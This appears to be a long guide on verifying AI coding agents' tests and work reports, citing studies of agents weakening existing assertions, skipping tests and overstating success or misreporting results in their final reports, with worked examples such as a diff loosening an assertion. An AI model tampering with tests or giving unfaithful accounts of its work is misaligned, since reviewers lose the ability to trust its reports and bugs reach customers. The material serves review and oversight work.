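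These tests lose their value as the agent learns about them. If the reviewer passes on every failure message and asks for another attempt, the agent is effectively running the tests through the reviewer. It is better to describe the broken requirement in words, without the test's input or expected value, and to write new held-out tests from time to time. The tests must also check only what the requirement specifies, or they will reject correct work, as some of the SWE-bench Pro tests in OpenAI's audit did.

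### Patches that passed the tests and failed review

Passing held-out tests doesn't guarantee that a project would accept the change. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests, uses tests that agents don't receive. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the benchmark applies the agent's patch and runs fail-to-pass tests, which should fail before the patch and pass after it, and tests that should pass both before and after.

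METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared those results with the judgement of people who maintain the code. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, and decided whether they would merge each one. METR didn't tell them whether a patch came from a person or a model.

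The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They approved only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%. If the maintainers approved 34% of a model's patches, the model would score 50%.

Before the adjustment, the maintainers would have merged between a third and a half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and after it, about half. The adjustment is uncertain because with only 47 human patches, the true approval rate could easily be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't account for this uncertainty. METR got a similar result when it counted every patch the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

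Some of the patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which tests don't normally check, so this doesn't mean that half were broken. Others failed to solve the reported problem or damaged other code. These failures matter most here because the tests passed even though the product was wrong.

METR lists several reasons for caution. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so the result doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable patches. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and they might have recognised some of the human patches. METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

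### Changes to existing tests

An agent that can edit the test files has another way to get a passing run. Suppose the shop already has a correct test for the $50 order, and it fails on the agent's code. This edit makes it pass:

```
-    assert total(50, member=False) == 50
+    assert total(50, member=False) >= 50
```

The agent could also delete the assertion or mark the test to be skipped. Edits like these are easy to miss in a pull request with hundreds of new test lines, so the reviewer should look at changes to existing tests separately. If `main` holds the old version and the agent's work is committed, these commands help:

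```
git diff --diff-filter=MDR main -- tests/
git restore --source=main -- tests/
pytest tests/
git restore -- tests/
```

The first command lists only test files that the agent modified, deleted or renamed. The reviewer looks for removed assertions, new skip markers, wider tolerances and exact values that have become ranges. The next two commands run the old tests on the new code, and the last one brings back the agent's versions. (If the agent deleted a test file, the old copy will remain, and `git status` will show it.)

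When an old test fails on the new code, either the requirement has changed or the agent has broken something. If the agent edits an old test, it should point to the sentence in the requirement that justifies the edit. Some edits will be justified, because correcting T3 also means changing an existing expected value.

The limited evidence so far suggests that crude tampering is uncommon in ordinary work. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents programming tasks in up to 20 small repositories each. The agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as expected, since the tasks asked for new tests. An automatic screen then looked for three signs of tampering:

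| Sign | Steps |
|---|---|
| The agent added a skip marker | 0 |
| The agent's version passed, but the original tests failed | 0 |
| The agent removed assertion lines from an existing test file | 45 |

The agents removed 101 assertion lines in those 45 steps. The count doesn't show how many removals weakened a test, because replacing an outdated expected value also removes a line. The second row suggests that the edits weren't hiding damage that the original tests would have caught.

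The agents had little reason to tamper with the tests. Each application file had 57 to 123 lines, and the finished programs passed more than 90% of the hidden tests on average, so agents probably met few tests they couldn't pass honestly. More worryingly, agents reported work as complete when the hidden tests contradicted them. A screen for removed assertions would also miss a tolerance that an agent loosened in a constant elsewhere in the file. But assertion lines disappeared in about one step in eleven, so those changes are worth reading and few enough to read quickly.

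## Checking an agent's report against the record of its test runs

When an agent finishes a task, it writes a work report, its own account of what it changed, ran and established. For many changes, this is all a person reads, because a developer who comes back later hasn't seen the agent's commands, and the log of a long session is tedious to read. An agent that continues the work in a new session may also have no other account of what happened before.

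The sentence a reviewer most wants to find there is "all tests pass". It runs together the answers to four questions:

- Did the tests run?
- Which version of the code did they run on?
- What was the result, counting skipped tests as well as failed ones?
- Does that result establish what the agent claims about the product?

The reviewer can answer the first three questions from the record of the session. The log contains the commands and their output, the test runner prints its counts and returns an exit code, and version control gives every commit an identifier. To answer the last question, the reviewer has to compare what the tests checked with what the agent claims.

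### Unfaithful claims in real sessions

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations between developers and agents working on public software projects. It calls a claim unfaithful if the agent's record contradicts it or doesn't support it. Such a claim can be an honest mistake, and an unsupported one may be true.

To find out what these claims look like, the researchers started with 1,221 passages that an earlier study had marked as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept only the 395 claims that the developer had challenged and where the agent had then admitted or corrected the problem. They compared each claim with the original request and the session's record, and could establish what was wrong with 339. Two researchers sorted these independently and agreed fairly well (an average kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance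 and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent updated one form and reported all changes in place, but other controls on the same page still worked the old way |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent added four to-do files to six existing ones and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without isolating it |
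| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as deployed and healthy, but the health check was for an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

Only 21 of the claims, about 6%, misstated the outcome of a check or lookup, so confirming that the tests passed rules out only a small part of what can be wrong with a report. Far more often, the agent did real work but overstated it. In 110 claims, part of the promised work was missing. In another 71, the agent promised behaviour under a condition the code didn't handle, and in 56 it treated an intermediate result as proof that a feature worked. These numbers cover only errors that a developer noticed and the agent admitted, so they probably underrepresent errors that are hard to notice.

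To estimate how often reports contain unfaithful claims, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 435 reports, each from a different session. One researcher checked the claims against the record and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The researchers didn't count claims they couldn't settle, so the true share may be higher. The developers had all chosen to publish their session logs, and results may differ inside companies.

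If a team accepts five such reports without checking them, and the reports are independent, there is about a 90% chance (1 − 0.6276⁵) that at least one contains a false or unsupported claim. Reports by the same agent on the same project probably tend to go wrong together, which would lower that chance. The claim may also be minor, such as a miscounted to-do list.

After a developer challenged a claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more developer turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of the cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the developer's reading and thinking. Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, though some of that may have been annoyance at software that still didn't work.

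### Three reports that claimed too much

In the first case, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting. The agent filtered the output to lines containing "Checked", which left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean." That line means only that Biome ran and changed nothing. Biome can print the same line when it also reports errors, and a later check did find a formatting error. The exit code or the unfiltered output would have been better evidence.

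The second agent had to update a pull request. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, pushed the result and reported "Done." The pull request came from a branch in the contributor's copy of the project, but the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. The developer noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then tried another branch name, which didn't help, before it found the right repository. No test could have caught this mistake, so the reviewer has to compare the identifier of the commit the agent tested with the one at the head of the pull request.

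The third involved a plugin that hung when OpenCode, a coding-agent program, started. The agent rebuilt the plugin and ran a standalone test with a mock in place of OpenCode's client. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should now start normally. The user tried it at once, and it hung again. The test result was accurate, but the test had never used OpenCode's real services. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the standalone result and added that startup in OpenCode still needed to be checked.

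### What a clean report is worth when the work has failed

An agent can describe its test run accurately and still be wrong about whether its code works. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving ten models 280 sequences of 20 requests, based on the histories of real Python projects, and running hidden tests after each request. The agents had run tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. Of the submissions that failed the hidden tests, 59% followed a local test run with no failures.

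Submissions that followed a passing run failed 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions, so knowing that a run had passed barely helped identify the faulty ones. Some of the failures may not have been the agents' fault, since an AI judge initially suspected the hidden tests or the request's wording in a third of them.

An agent's log sometimes already shows a test failure that later appears in the hidden run. Cuadron and Gupta compared the agents' test output with the hidden results for 300 failed submissions from five models. In at least 43 of them (14%), the agent's output named a test that later failed in the hidden run, and the last mention of that test reported a failure. The real number is probably higher because agents often print only a summary. A reviewer can look for such cases by searching the log for "failed" and checking whether each test named there passed in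 a later run.

In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents keep building on their own code. They reported a step complete, without naming any failing check or missing requirement, in 52% of the steps that failed and 73% of the steps that passed. If half of all steps passed, such a report would raise the chance that a step was right only from 50% to 58%. Many of the failed sessions contained evidence of the defect. In one, an agent was moving a program from Python 2 to 3.14 when its own type checker flagged 11 methods, and the agent judged these acceptable.

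Passing tests are even weaker evidence if earlier work was wrong. In *FeatureArc*, among stages where the agent's own tests passed, about three quarters of those that followed a faulty stage failed the hidden tests, compared with 28.7% of those that followed a correct one. Harder tasks may account for part of the difference, since they are likely to cause failures at both stages. It still makes sense to check reports in the order the agent wrote them and to resolve any doubts about each one before the agent builds on that work.

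### Agents that rarely or never misreport

Agents rarely seem to claim that tests pass without having run any. In all 288 Claude Code and Codex steps whose commands Dhuri could read, the agent had run the tests before its final message.

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, compared agents' final messages with their command logs across 14 combinations of model and tool, with 18 short runs each. Parikh flagged a run if the agent claimed tests had passed without running them, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Most combinations had no flagged runs, but Claude Code had two and Gemini CLI had five. The count pools the three behaviours, so there is no separate rate for claiming passes without running tests.

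*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build or improve other AI agents, then checked the final reports against the builders' records. The records contradicted a claim of completion in 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 on improved ones. They didn't contradict any report that admitted partial failure. But a report could match the builder's records and still give a false impression of the product. Eleven of the newly built agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples their builders could see, but averaged 9.9 on held-out ones.

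Dhuri also looked for cases where an agent reported that its work was complete but the work failed more than half of the hidden tests. He found 11 in his main set of tasks, all by Codex in repositories that contained a file of coding rules. One rule required certain requests to include a key so that the program could recognise repeats. Codex applied it to requests that the task hadn't mentioned. Its own tests passed, as it reported, but the hidden tests never sent a key. Dhuri considers this reading of the rule defensible. The reports from the first step in each affected repository mentioned the key, so a reviewer who compared them with the task could have noticed the extra requirement. Two other cases, one by Codex and one by OpenCode, came from a separate set of tasks.

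The studies counted different things, which explains much of the variation in their results:

| Study | What counted | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | any claim that the record contradicts or doesn't support | 162 of 435 reports |
| Wang and colleagues | a claim of completion that the builder's records contradict | 9 of 61 reports |
| Parikh | any of three mismatches between message and log | none in most combinations, 5 of 18 runs at worst |
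| Dhuri | a claim of completion when over half of the hidden tests fail | 11 of 209 completion claims in the main set of tasks |
| *Multi-step SWE* | a report of completion without caveats after a failed step | 52% of failed steps |

A report with many claims has many chances to fail the test in the first row, while the next three rows cover only a few serious kinds of error. The last row starts from failures, so it measures how often reports hide them, not how often reports are wrong. The tasks also differed, since Dhuri's and Parikh's agents worked in small repositories built for the experiments, whereas the 435 reports came from real development work. An agent that never invents a test result may therefore still overstate what its tests prove.

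### Checking one report claim by claim

Suppose the reviewer has asked the agent to fix the free-shipping bug, correct T3, and add two tests from the reviewer's own list: a non-member's order of $49.99 and a member's order of $55. The session's record contains these steps:

```
commit 3f2a    change ">" to ">=", correct T3, add two tests
$ pytest tests/test_pricing.py
5 passed, 1 skipped
exit code 0
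commit 9c41    tidy up total()
$ git push     pull request now at 9c41
```

Before looking at the record, the reviewer puts each sentence of the report in a table and writes down what would support it. The reviewer then checks the record and marks a claim "contradicted" if the record shows something else, or "unsupported" if nothing in the record establishes the claim, though it may be true.

| Sentence in the report | Record that would support it | What the record contains | Verdict |
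|---|---|---|---|
| "I changed the limit check to >=." | the difference between `main` and 9c41 | the changed line | supported |
| "I added tests for both orders." | two new tests with the right inputs and totals, and a count that rises from four to six | both | supported |
| "All six tests pass." | `pytest` on 9c41: 6 passed, 0 failed, 0 skipped, exit code 0 | 5 passed, 1 skipped, exit code 0, on 3f2a | contradicted |
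| "The rest of the shop's tests still pass." | the full suite on 9c41, with the usual number of tests and exit code 0 | no such run | unsupported |
| "The fix is on the pull request." | the pull request's latest commit | 9c41, which includes the fix | supported |
| "Checkout now charges everyone correctly." | orders placed through the real checkout, with the charges that the rule requires | tests that call `total` directly | unsupported |

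In the third row, one test didn't run, and the agent changed the code after the others had passed. The exit code of 0 doesn't show either problem, since pytest returns 0 even when tests are skipped.

The reviewer now runs the tests on 9c41 and again gets five passes and one skip. The skipped test is the one for the member's $55 order. With the skip marker removed, it fails:

```
E       assert 49.5 == 54.5
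```

While tidying up, the agent had changed the code to compare the list price, instead of the discounted price, with the $50 limit. The other five tests can't detect this bug. The table led the reviewer to the test that found it.

The record has to come from somewhere the agent can't edit. Test output pasted into the agent's report doesn't meet this requirement, because the agent could have altered it. A service that automatically runs the tests after each push can store the command, commit identifier, test counts and exit code together.

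The reviewer can also ask for reports that are easier to check. Yang and colleagues recommend that, with each claim of success, the agent state the version it checked, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and what remains unverified. In the shipping example, the agent could have written, "On 3f2a, five pricing tests passed and I skipped the member's $55 order. I haven't tested 9c41, the rest of the suite or the checkout." The researchers haven't tested whether such reports lead to better decisions. They also warn against rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims, because an agent could then leave out work it had done.

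### What a rerun can settle

The most direct way to check a claim about test results is to run the tests again in a clean environment. The reviewer, or an automatic service, checks out the pull request's exact commit on a fresh machine or container, installs only the libraries that the project lists, and runs the full suite. This shows whether the tests run on that commit and what results they give. It also exposes tests that passed only because of a file the agent never committed or a library it had installed by hand.

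Rerunning the tests can't verify claims that go beyond them. If T3 still expected 55 and the code still had the bug, T3 would pass on every machine. The plugin's mock-client test would also pass, and the plugin would still hang. Rerunning the 225 tests would reveal the wrong branch only if the reviewer ran them on the code from the pull request and something failed. To test an explanation of a bug's cause, someone has to run a separate experiment, changing only the suspected component and checking whether the symptom disappears.

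A failed rerun doesn't always mean the agent's report was wrong. The clean machine used for the rerun may lack a password or a service that the tests need. A test may also fail by chance, though Cuadron and Gupta found that only 60 of 4,787 failed requests included a failing test that passed when they ran it again.

### An automated checker for reports

Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra. The checker receives a report and the session's record up to that point, lists the claims it can check, compares each with the record, and returns a verdict with the evidence. Its instructions draw on the four categories of unfaithful claim. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

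They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, using their own verdicts as the standard. The counts below follow from the percentages they published:

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake, of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Precision (share of flagged claims that were unfaithful) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
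| Recall (share of unfaithful claims caught) | 86.98% | 59.71% |

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but users had to press a "Load more" button to see more items. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, but asking the simple question didn't reveal it. FaithDetector could also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't checked that the file existed. The researchers had accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

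The experiment doesn't show which part of FaithDetector's procedure caused the difference in results. A reviewer who uses a model for this job can still copy the approach by asking it to list every checkable claim with the evidence for each, instead of asking whether anything looks wrong.

Even with FaithDetector, about one unfaithful claim got through for every six or seven reports. The true rate may be higher, because the test left out claims that the researchers couldn't settle or hadn't identified, and they acknowledge that their own verdicts may share some of the detector's errors.

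The checker also can't tell whether the tests are right, since it only compares the report with the record. If T3 wrongly expects 55 and passes, the claim "all tests pass" matches the record even though the program is faulty. Models are much worse at judging the program itself. When Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models whether finished implementations were correct, the models were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones.

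## Deciding how far to rely on agents' reports and how much to check

Checking a six-sentence report on the shipping fix took a table, a search through the session's record and a new test run. A team that receives dozens of reports a week can't do this for every sentence, so it has to choose which claims to accept and which to check. Calibrated reliance means relying on a source as much as its measured accuracy justifies.

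An agent's accuracy differs between kinds of claim, so a single level of trust is too crude. Suppose a team finds that its agent is right 99 times in 100 when it reports which tests ran, but only 7 times in 10 when it says a feature works. A reviewer who trusts both claims equally will either waste time checking which tests ran or approve broken features.

### Too much reliance and too little

Overreliance means accepting claims more readily than their accuracy and the possible harm justify. Accepting one false claim doesn't prove overreliance, because a sensible policy of checking some claims and accepting others will sometimes miss one. A missed false claim can let a bug reach customers, or leave a test like T3 in the suite, where it makes the bug look intentional.

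Needless distrust, the opposite mistake, delays good work and takes time from the claims that need attention. It can also damage the suite, because an agent told to "fix" a correct test may break it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that testing every piece of agent output by default creates work that many tasks don't warrant.

A rough rule for a single claim is to check it when

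chance the claim is false × chance the check reveals it × loss if nobody notices > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes $30 of a reviewer's time and would reveal 80% of false claims, and one claim in ten is false. The check is worthwhile if a false claim would cost more than $375 (30 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8)). A wrong label on an internal page won't cost that much, but overcharging customers by $5 reaches that amount after 75 orders. The loss is usually a guess, but a rough guess is often enough to distinguish such cases.

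### Why people accept claims without checking

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) cites experimental evidence that people rely on an AI more when checking its output takes more effort. One researcher in the paper's own survey wrote of AI-written code that "the more complicated it gets, the less I read it". This is a problem because mistakes are easiest to miss in complicated code.

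A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer easier to accept. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments with AI tools that recommend answers, in which explanations could make people rely on the AI more whether or not it was right. In the experiment with 86 programmers, comments on assertions didn't significantly improve accuracy. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) claims that AI-written code looks so polished that its bugs are harder to spot. This is plausible, but it is a practitioner's view rather than an experimental result.

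A run of correct reports probably lowers vigilance. If one report in 50 is wrong, a reviewer who checks them all will usually find nothing, and checking a little less each time will seem reasonable. The evidence for this in test review is indirect. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) cites older research on automation, which found that it can make people less involved in monitoring and make it harder for them to step in when something goes wrong. O'Brien and colleagues cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in an AI tool reported scrutinizing its output less. Neither result shows how many correct reports it takes before a reviewer stops checking.

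Responsibility also becomes less clear when an agent writes the code, the tests and the summary. Wang and colleagues point out that someone then has to check whether the tests capture the intended behaviour. A reviewer may assume they do, while the developer who gave the agent its task assumes the reviewer will check. According to Inc. Russia, 47% of the 377 engineers and team leads in LeadDev's *AI Code Review Report 2026* said their companies have agents check code that the same systems wrote. Only 14% reported clear, consistently applied rules for reviewing AI-written code. These answers show that many teams haven't settled who checks what, but not that anyone felt less responsible.

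### Twelve kinds of overreliance on test agents

Enoiu divides overreliance in testing into an agency problem, where engineers may give up control over decisions such as what to test, and an assurance problem, where they may accept test results as evidence without enough scrutiny.

Besides writing tests, his "test agents" can watch for changes in a program, keep explicit goals, choose, run and rewrite tests, and delegate work to other agents. In his example, an industrial control system gets a new requirement. Agent A rewrites the tests of boundary values and asks agent B to check how inputs interact. B reports no failures, but it has tried only single interactions. Agent C notices that an important combination remains untested, but the engineer can't tell this from the summary they receive.

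Enoiu lists twelve places where an engineer can accept too much. The last column applies them to the shop:

| Kind of overreliance | What the engineer accepts | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | the agent's choice of what to test | it tests prices, but the change also affects refunds |
| Strategy | the agent's testing technique | it tests values near $50 but never combines the limit with the discount |
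| Claim | what a test supposedly demonstrates | "large orders ship free" |
| Reason | a plausible reason for having a test agent | an agent that "guards discounts" repeats existing tests |
| Evidence | logs, coverage or summaries, without asking if they are relevant | 100% coverage |
| Argument | a coherent rationale with a weak link | "every line ran, so the limit is right" |
| Execution | a summary of the test run | "all six tests pass", when one was skipped |
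| Oracle | an expected result with weak support | T3 expects 55 |
| Delegation | another agent's handling of a subtask | the second agent tested payments only with a mock |
| Regeneration | rewritten tests as equal or better | the new suite has lost the member's $55 order |
| Escalation | that the agent will ask for help when it needs to | it guessed when to round $49.995 |
| Maintenance | that an updated test keeps its purpose | `== 50` has become `>= 50` |

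Enoiu calls this conceptual framework a working taxonomy and acknowledges that its claims remain interpretive without case studies. The categories also overlap, so a study would need rules for counting cases that fit more than one. For example, a reviewer who accepts T3 because its comment sounds right has relied too much on a claim, an argument and an oracle.

For now, the list is more useful as a set of questions, particularly about delegation and escalation, which a reviewer who looks only at test files could easily miss. Enoiu suggests measuring how often people accept incorrect claims, challenge outputs, inspect evidence and override the agent. Needless distrust would also raise the number of challenges, so a study should record how many challenged outputs were wrong.

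### How people say they check AI output

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers who write code to describe one recent task they had done with AI and how they judged the result. It ran in July and August 2025, mostly at US universities, and ChatGPT was the main tool for 62% of respondents. The team classified 506 usable accounts, some of which mentioned several checks:

| Check | Share of accounts |
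|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Inspected a plot | 16.2% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain the code | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |
| Compared with another AI tool | 0.4% |

The team counted phrases such as "I tested it" as running the code unless the account mentioned a test suite, so the 2.8% figure for automated tests may be too low. People may also have left out checks they thought too obvious to mention. Even so, 28.7% of the same respondents said they regularly used unit tests in their work, so many who knew how to test apparently didn't do so for the task they described.

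Respondents who were more confident in their own judgement didn't reliably report different checks, or more of them (a correlation of 0.05). They tended to be more confident in the tool (0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). A reviewer who feels sure about AI output may therefore just have a high opinion of the tool. Experienced programmers didn't report more checks than beginners.

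Running what an agent wrote is a reasonable first check of a program but a poor check of a test, because a test that enforces a fault, such as T3, also runs and passes.

Professional developers describe their trust as conditional. In the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, 14,304 people answered a question about trust in AI output:

| Answer | Share |
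|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it only for low-risk tasks | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four kinds of trust to get 87% and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The comparison is misleading because the answer options changed. In 2025, 46% said they distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% said they trusted it (ADTmag, 2026). Someone who distrusts AI's accuracy in general can still trust an answer they have just verified, so the same person could count as distrustful in 2025 and trusting in 2026. The respondents also chose to take part, so they aren't a random sample of developers (Our World in Data, *Share of professional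 software developers using AI tools*, 2026).

The tasks developers use AI for fit this caution better. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% use AI to generate code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

Other surveys suggest that many developers distrust AI-generated code but don't always check it, though some of these surveys come from companies that sell checking tools. Sonar, which sells code-analysis software, reports in its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, while only 48% always check it before committing it. If both figures cover the same people, at least 48% neither fully trust the code nor always check it. Because "fully" and "always" are extreme answers, this group could include a developer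 who skips the check only on changes such as a one-line edit to a private script, which may be a reasonable choice. The report also has a chapter that presents Sonar's own product as "the essential verification layer for AI code", so the company has a commercial interest in making the gap between distrust and checking look large.

In LeadDev's survey, 82% said people still manually review most or all AI-written code. But 58% said staff understand only the general intent of this code, and another 11% said they mainly check that it runs and passes the automated tests. So a team can have a person approve every change without anyone working out whether the tests' expected values are right.

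These surveys recorded what developers said they did, without observing them. Developers said they were cautious, and many of the checks they described were light, but the surveys can't show how often a light check let a bug through.

### What the proposed remedies do

Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer has the best experimental support. O'Brien and colleagues cite evidence that making people engage with a task first reduces overreliance, though it takes more effort. That evidence comes from AI decision aids, so the benefit may not be the same size in test review. A reviewer can easily apply the method to expected values by working them out before opening the test file. Nobody can work out in advance whether "all tests pass" is true, but the reviewer can decide beforehand what evidence would support it.

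Showing raw evidence beside each claim makes checking take less effort, which should help if effort is what stops people. But the available support is mostly about preferences. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 93% said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite their sources, which doesn't show that they open the sources or catch more mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues also cite an observation of 22 data analysts who began by checking what the AI had done and turned to the data once something looked wrong. Studies disagree about whether inspecting data by eye exposes errors or creates false confidence. For a test report, a short record of the run therefore seems better than a long log, which a reviewer may open only if already suspicious.

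Some commercial coding tools indicate confidence by highlighting tokens according to the probability the model assigned them. In one study that O'Brien and colleagues cite, this highlighting didn't change programmers' behaviour. However, cues that flag likely errors can direct programmers' attention to them.

Another reason to doubt probability as a signal for tests is that buggy code in the prompt makes fault-enforcing tests more probable, as Zhao and colleagues found. If the prompt includes the faulty shipping function, the model may assign a high probability to T3's 55, and the highlighting would mark the wrong number as safe.

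The evidence on using a second model as a reviewer is mixed. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports a survey by TestMu AI, which sells testing tools, in which 29% of teams that have one model judge another's output were shipping code they didn't understand, compared with 15% of other teams. The second model may not be the cause, since teams with more AI-written code than they can read may be more likely both to add an AI reviewer and to merge code they don't understand. The figures also don't measure how well the second model catches defects, which is its purpose.

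The experiments on coding tasks are more informative because they compared models' verdicts with a known standard. FaithDetector found most of the unfaithful claims in reports, but the models Cuadron and Gupta tested judged programs correctly only about half the time. A second model is therefore more useful for checking a report than for confirming an expected value such as T3's.

Required sign-off makes one person answerable for a change. It may not improve the review, because the LeadDev figures show that people can approve code while understanding only its general intent. These surveys didn't compare defects with and without sign-off, so they can't show whether sign-off reduces them. Osmani (2026), a software engineer, recommends in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* that every change come with evidence that it works, which leaves human review for risk, intent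 and accountability.

A team that wants more than a signature can ask the reviewer to record one thing they confirmed themselves, such as "I worked out 54.50 for the member's $55 order from the rule and saw the test fail when I broke the discount." The note need only be a sentence long, and it is hard to write honestly without having done the check.

### Setting trust from a track record

A team can measure its agent's accuracy by checking a random sample of claims. An impression built over months of ordinary work is less reliable, because reviewers tend to check only the claims that look suspicious and never learn whether the others were true.

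1. Choose one kind of claim, such as "this test covers the requirement".
2. Number the recent reports, pick some at random, and pick one such claim at random from each.
3. Check each claim against the record, the requirement or the product, and count the false ones.

Suppose 20 claims are checked and none is false. The error rate could still be well above zero. If 10% of the agent's claims were false, there would be a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of drawing 20 true ones. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For *n* claims it solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so

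*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 claims this gives 13.9%. Dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer and is easy to do in one's head. The last column of this table puts the bound for a clean sample into the earlier rule, with a $30 check that reveals 80% of false claims:

| Claims checked | Upper bound if none is false | Upper bound if one is false | Check further claims if a false one would cost more than |
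|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | $270 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | $770 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | $3,770 |

A clean sample of 20 therefore justifies very little. A clean sample of 300 supports accepting similar claims without a check when a mistake would do little harm, but a $5 overcharge adds up to more than $3,770 after 755 orders. Using the upper bound is deliberately cautious, since the true rate is probably lower. That makes sense at the start, because 37% of the reports Yang and colleagues sampled contained at least one unfaithful claim.

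The calculation assumes that the audit recognises false claims. If the checker notices only half of them, the bound for 20 clean results doubles to about 28%, so rereading the claim isn't enough. The calculation also assumes that claims are independent. Claims from the same report are often wrong together, so the procedure takes only one from each. Reviewers should still follow up claims that look suspicious, but they should leave those out of the count, which covers only claims chosen at random.

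A track record also goes out of date. If the team switches to a new model, changes the agent's instructions or moves it to a different project, the old sample no longer describes the agent's current work. A small new sample can reveal a large decline. If 30% of the agent's claims were now false, the chance of finding no false claims in 20 checks would be less than one in a thousand.

A team can estimate how often its agents' claims are wrong by checking a random sample. But if it checks only a tenth of them, it will miss about nine in ten of the false ones, so it still has to check every claim where one mistake could do serious harm.

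### Allotting the checks by harm and reversibility

In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani suggests setting the depth of a review by what breaks if the code is wrong, how long the code will live and how many people need to understand it. A representative of JetBrains, which sells programming tools, similarly says in Gulf News' *90% of developers surveyed now use AI coding agents at work* that developers may be able to hand over more of an early prototype, while a critical service could need a person to review every change closely.

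How easily a change can be undone is a separate question from how much harm it does. Everyone can see a broken page, but the team can restore the old version in minutes, while an email to the wrong customers may do less damage but can't be taken back. The size of a change is a poor guide to either. The shipping fix changes one character, but it belongs in the last column below because it alters what customers pay. A prototype belongs in the first column only while it has no access to real customer data or live services, and the team should review it again if they decide to keep the code.

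The allocation below is a judgement based on the evidence in earlier sections. Nobody has tested it as a protocol, and teams should adjust it as they learn from their own audits and bugs where the checks are too light or too heavy.

| | Throwaway prototype | Internal sales report | Ordinary customer feature | Payment or access-control change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm if wrong** | lost working time | staff act on a wrong figure | customers can't complete a task | wrong charges or exposed data |
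| **Can the team undo it?** | yes, by deleting it | usually, by correcting the figure | usually, by restoring the old version | only partly: it can refund money but can't recall leaked data |
| **Expected results worked out from the requirement** | none | the main totals | each new rule and its boundaries | every rule, boundary and important combination, with the rule's owner |
| **Reading the assertions** | skip | those for the main totals | those for important behaviour | all of them, trying to break each one |
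| **Seeing tests fail** | skip | one planted fault | one planted fault for each new behaviour | one planted fault for each requirement |
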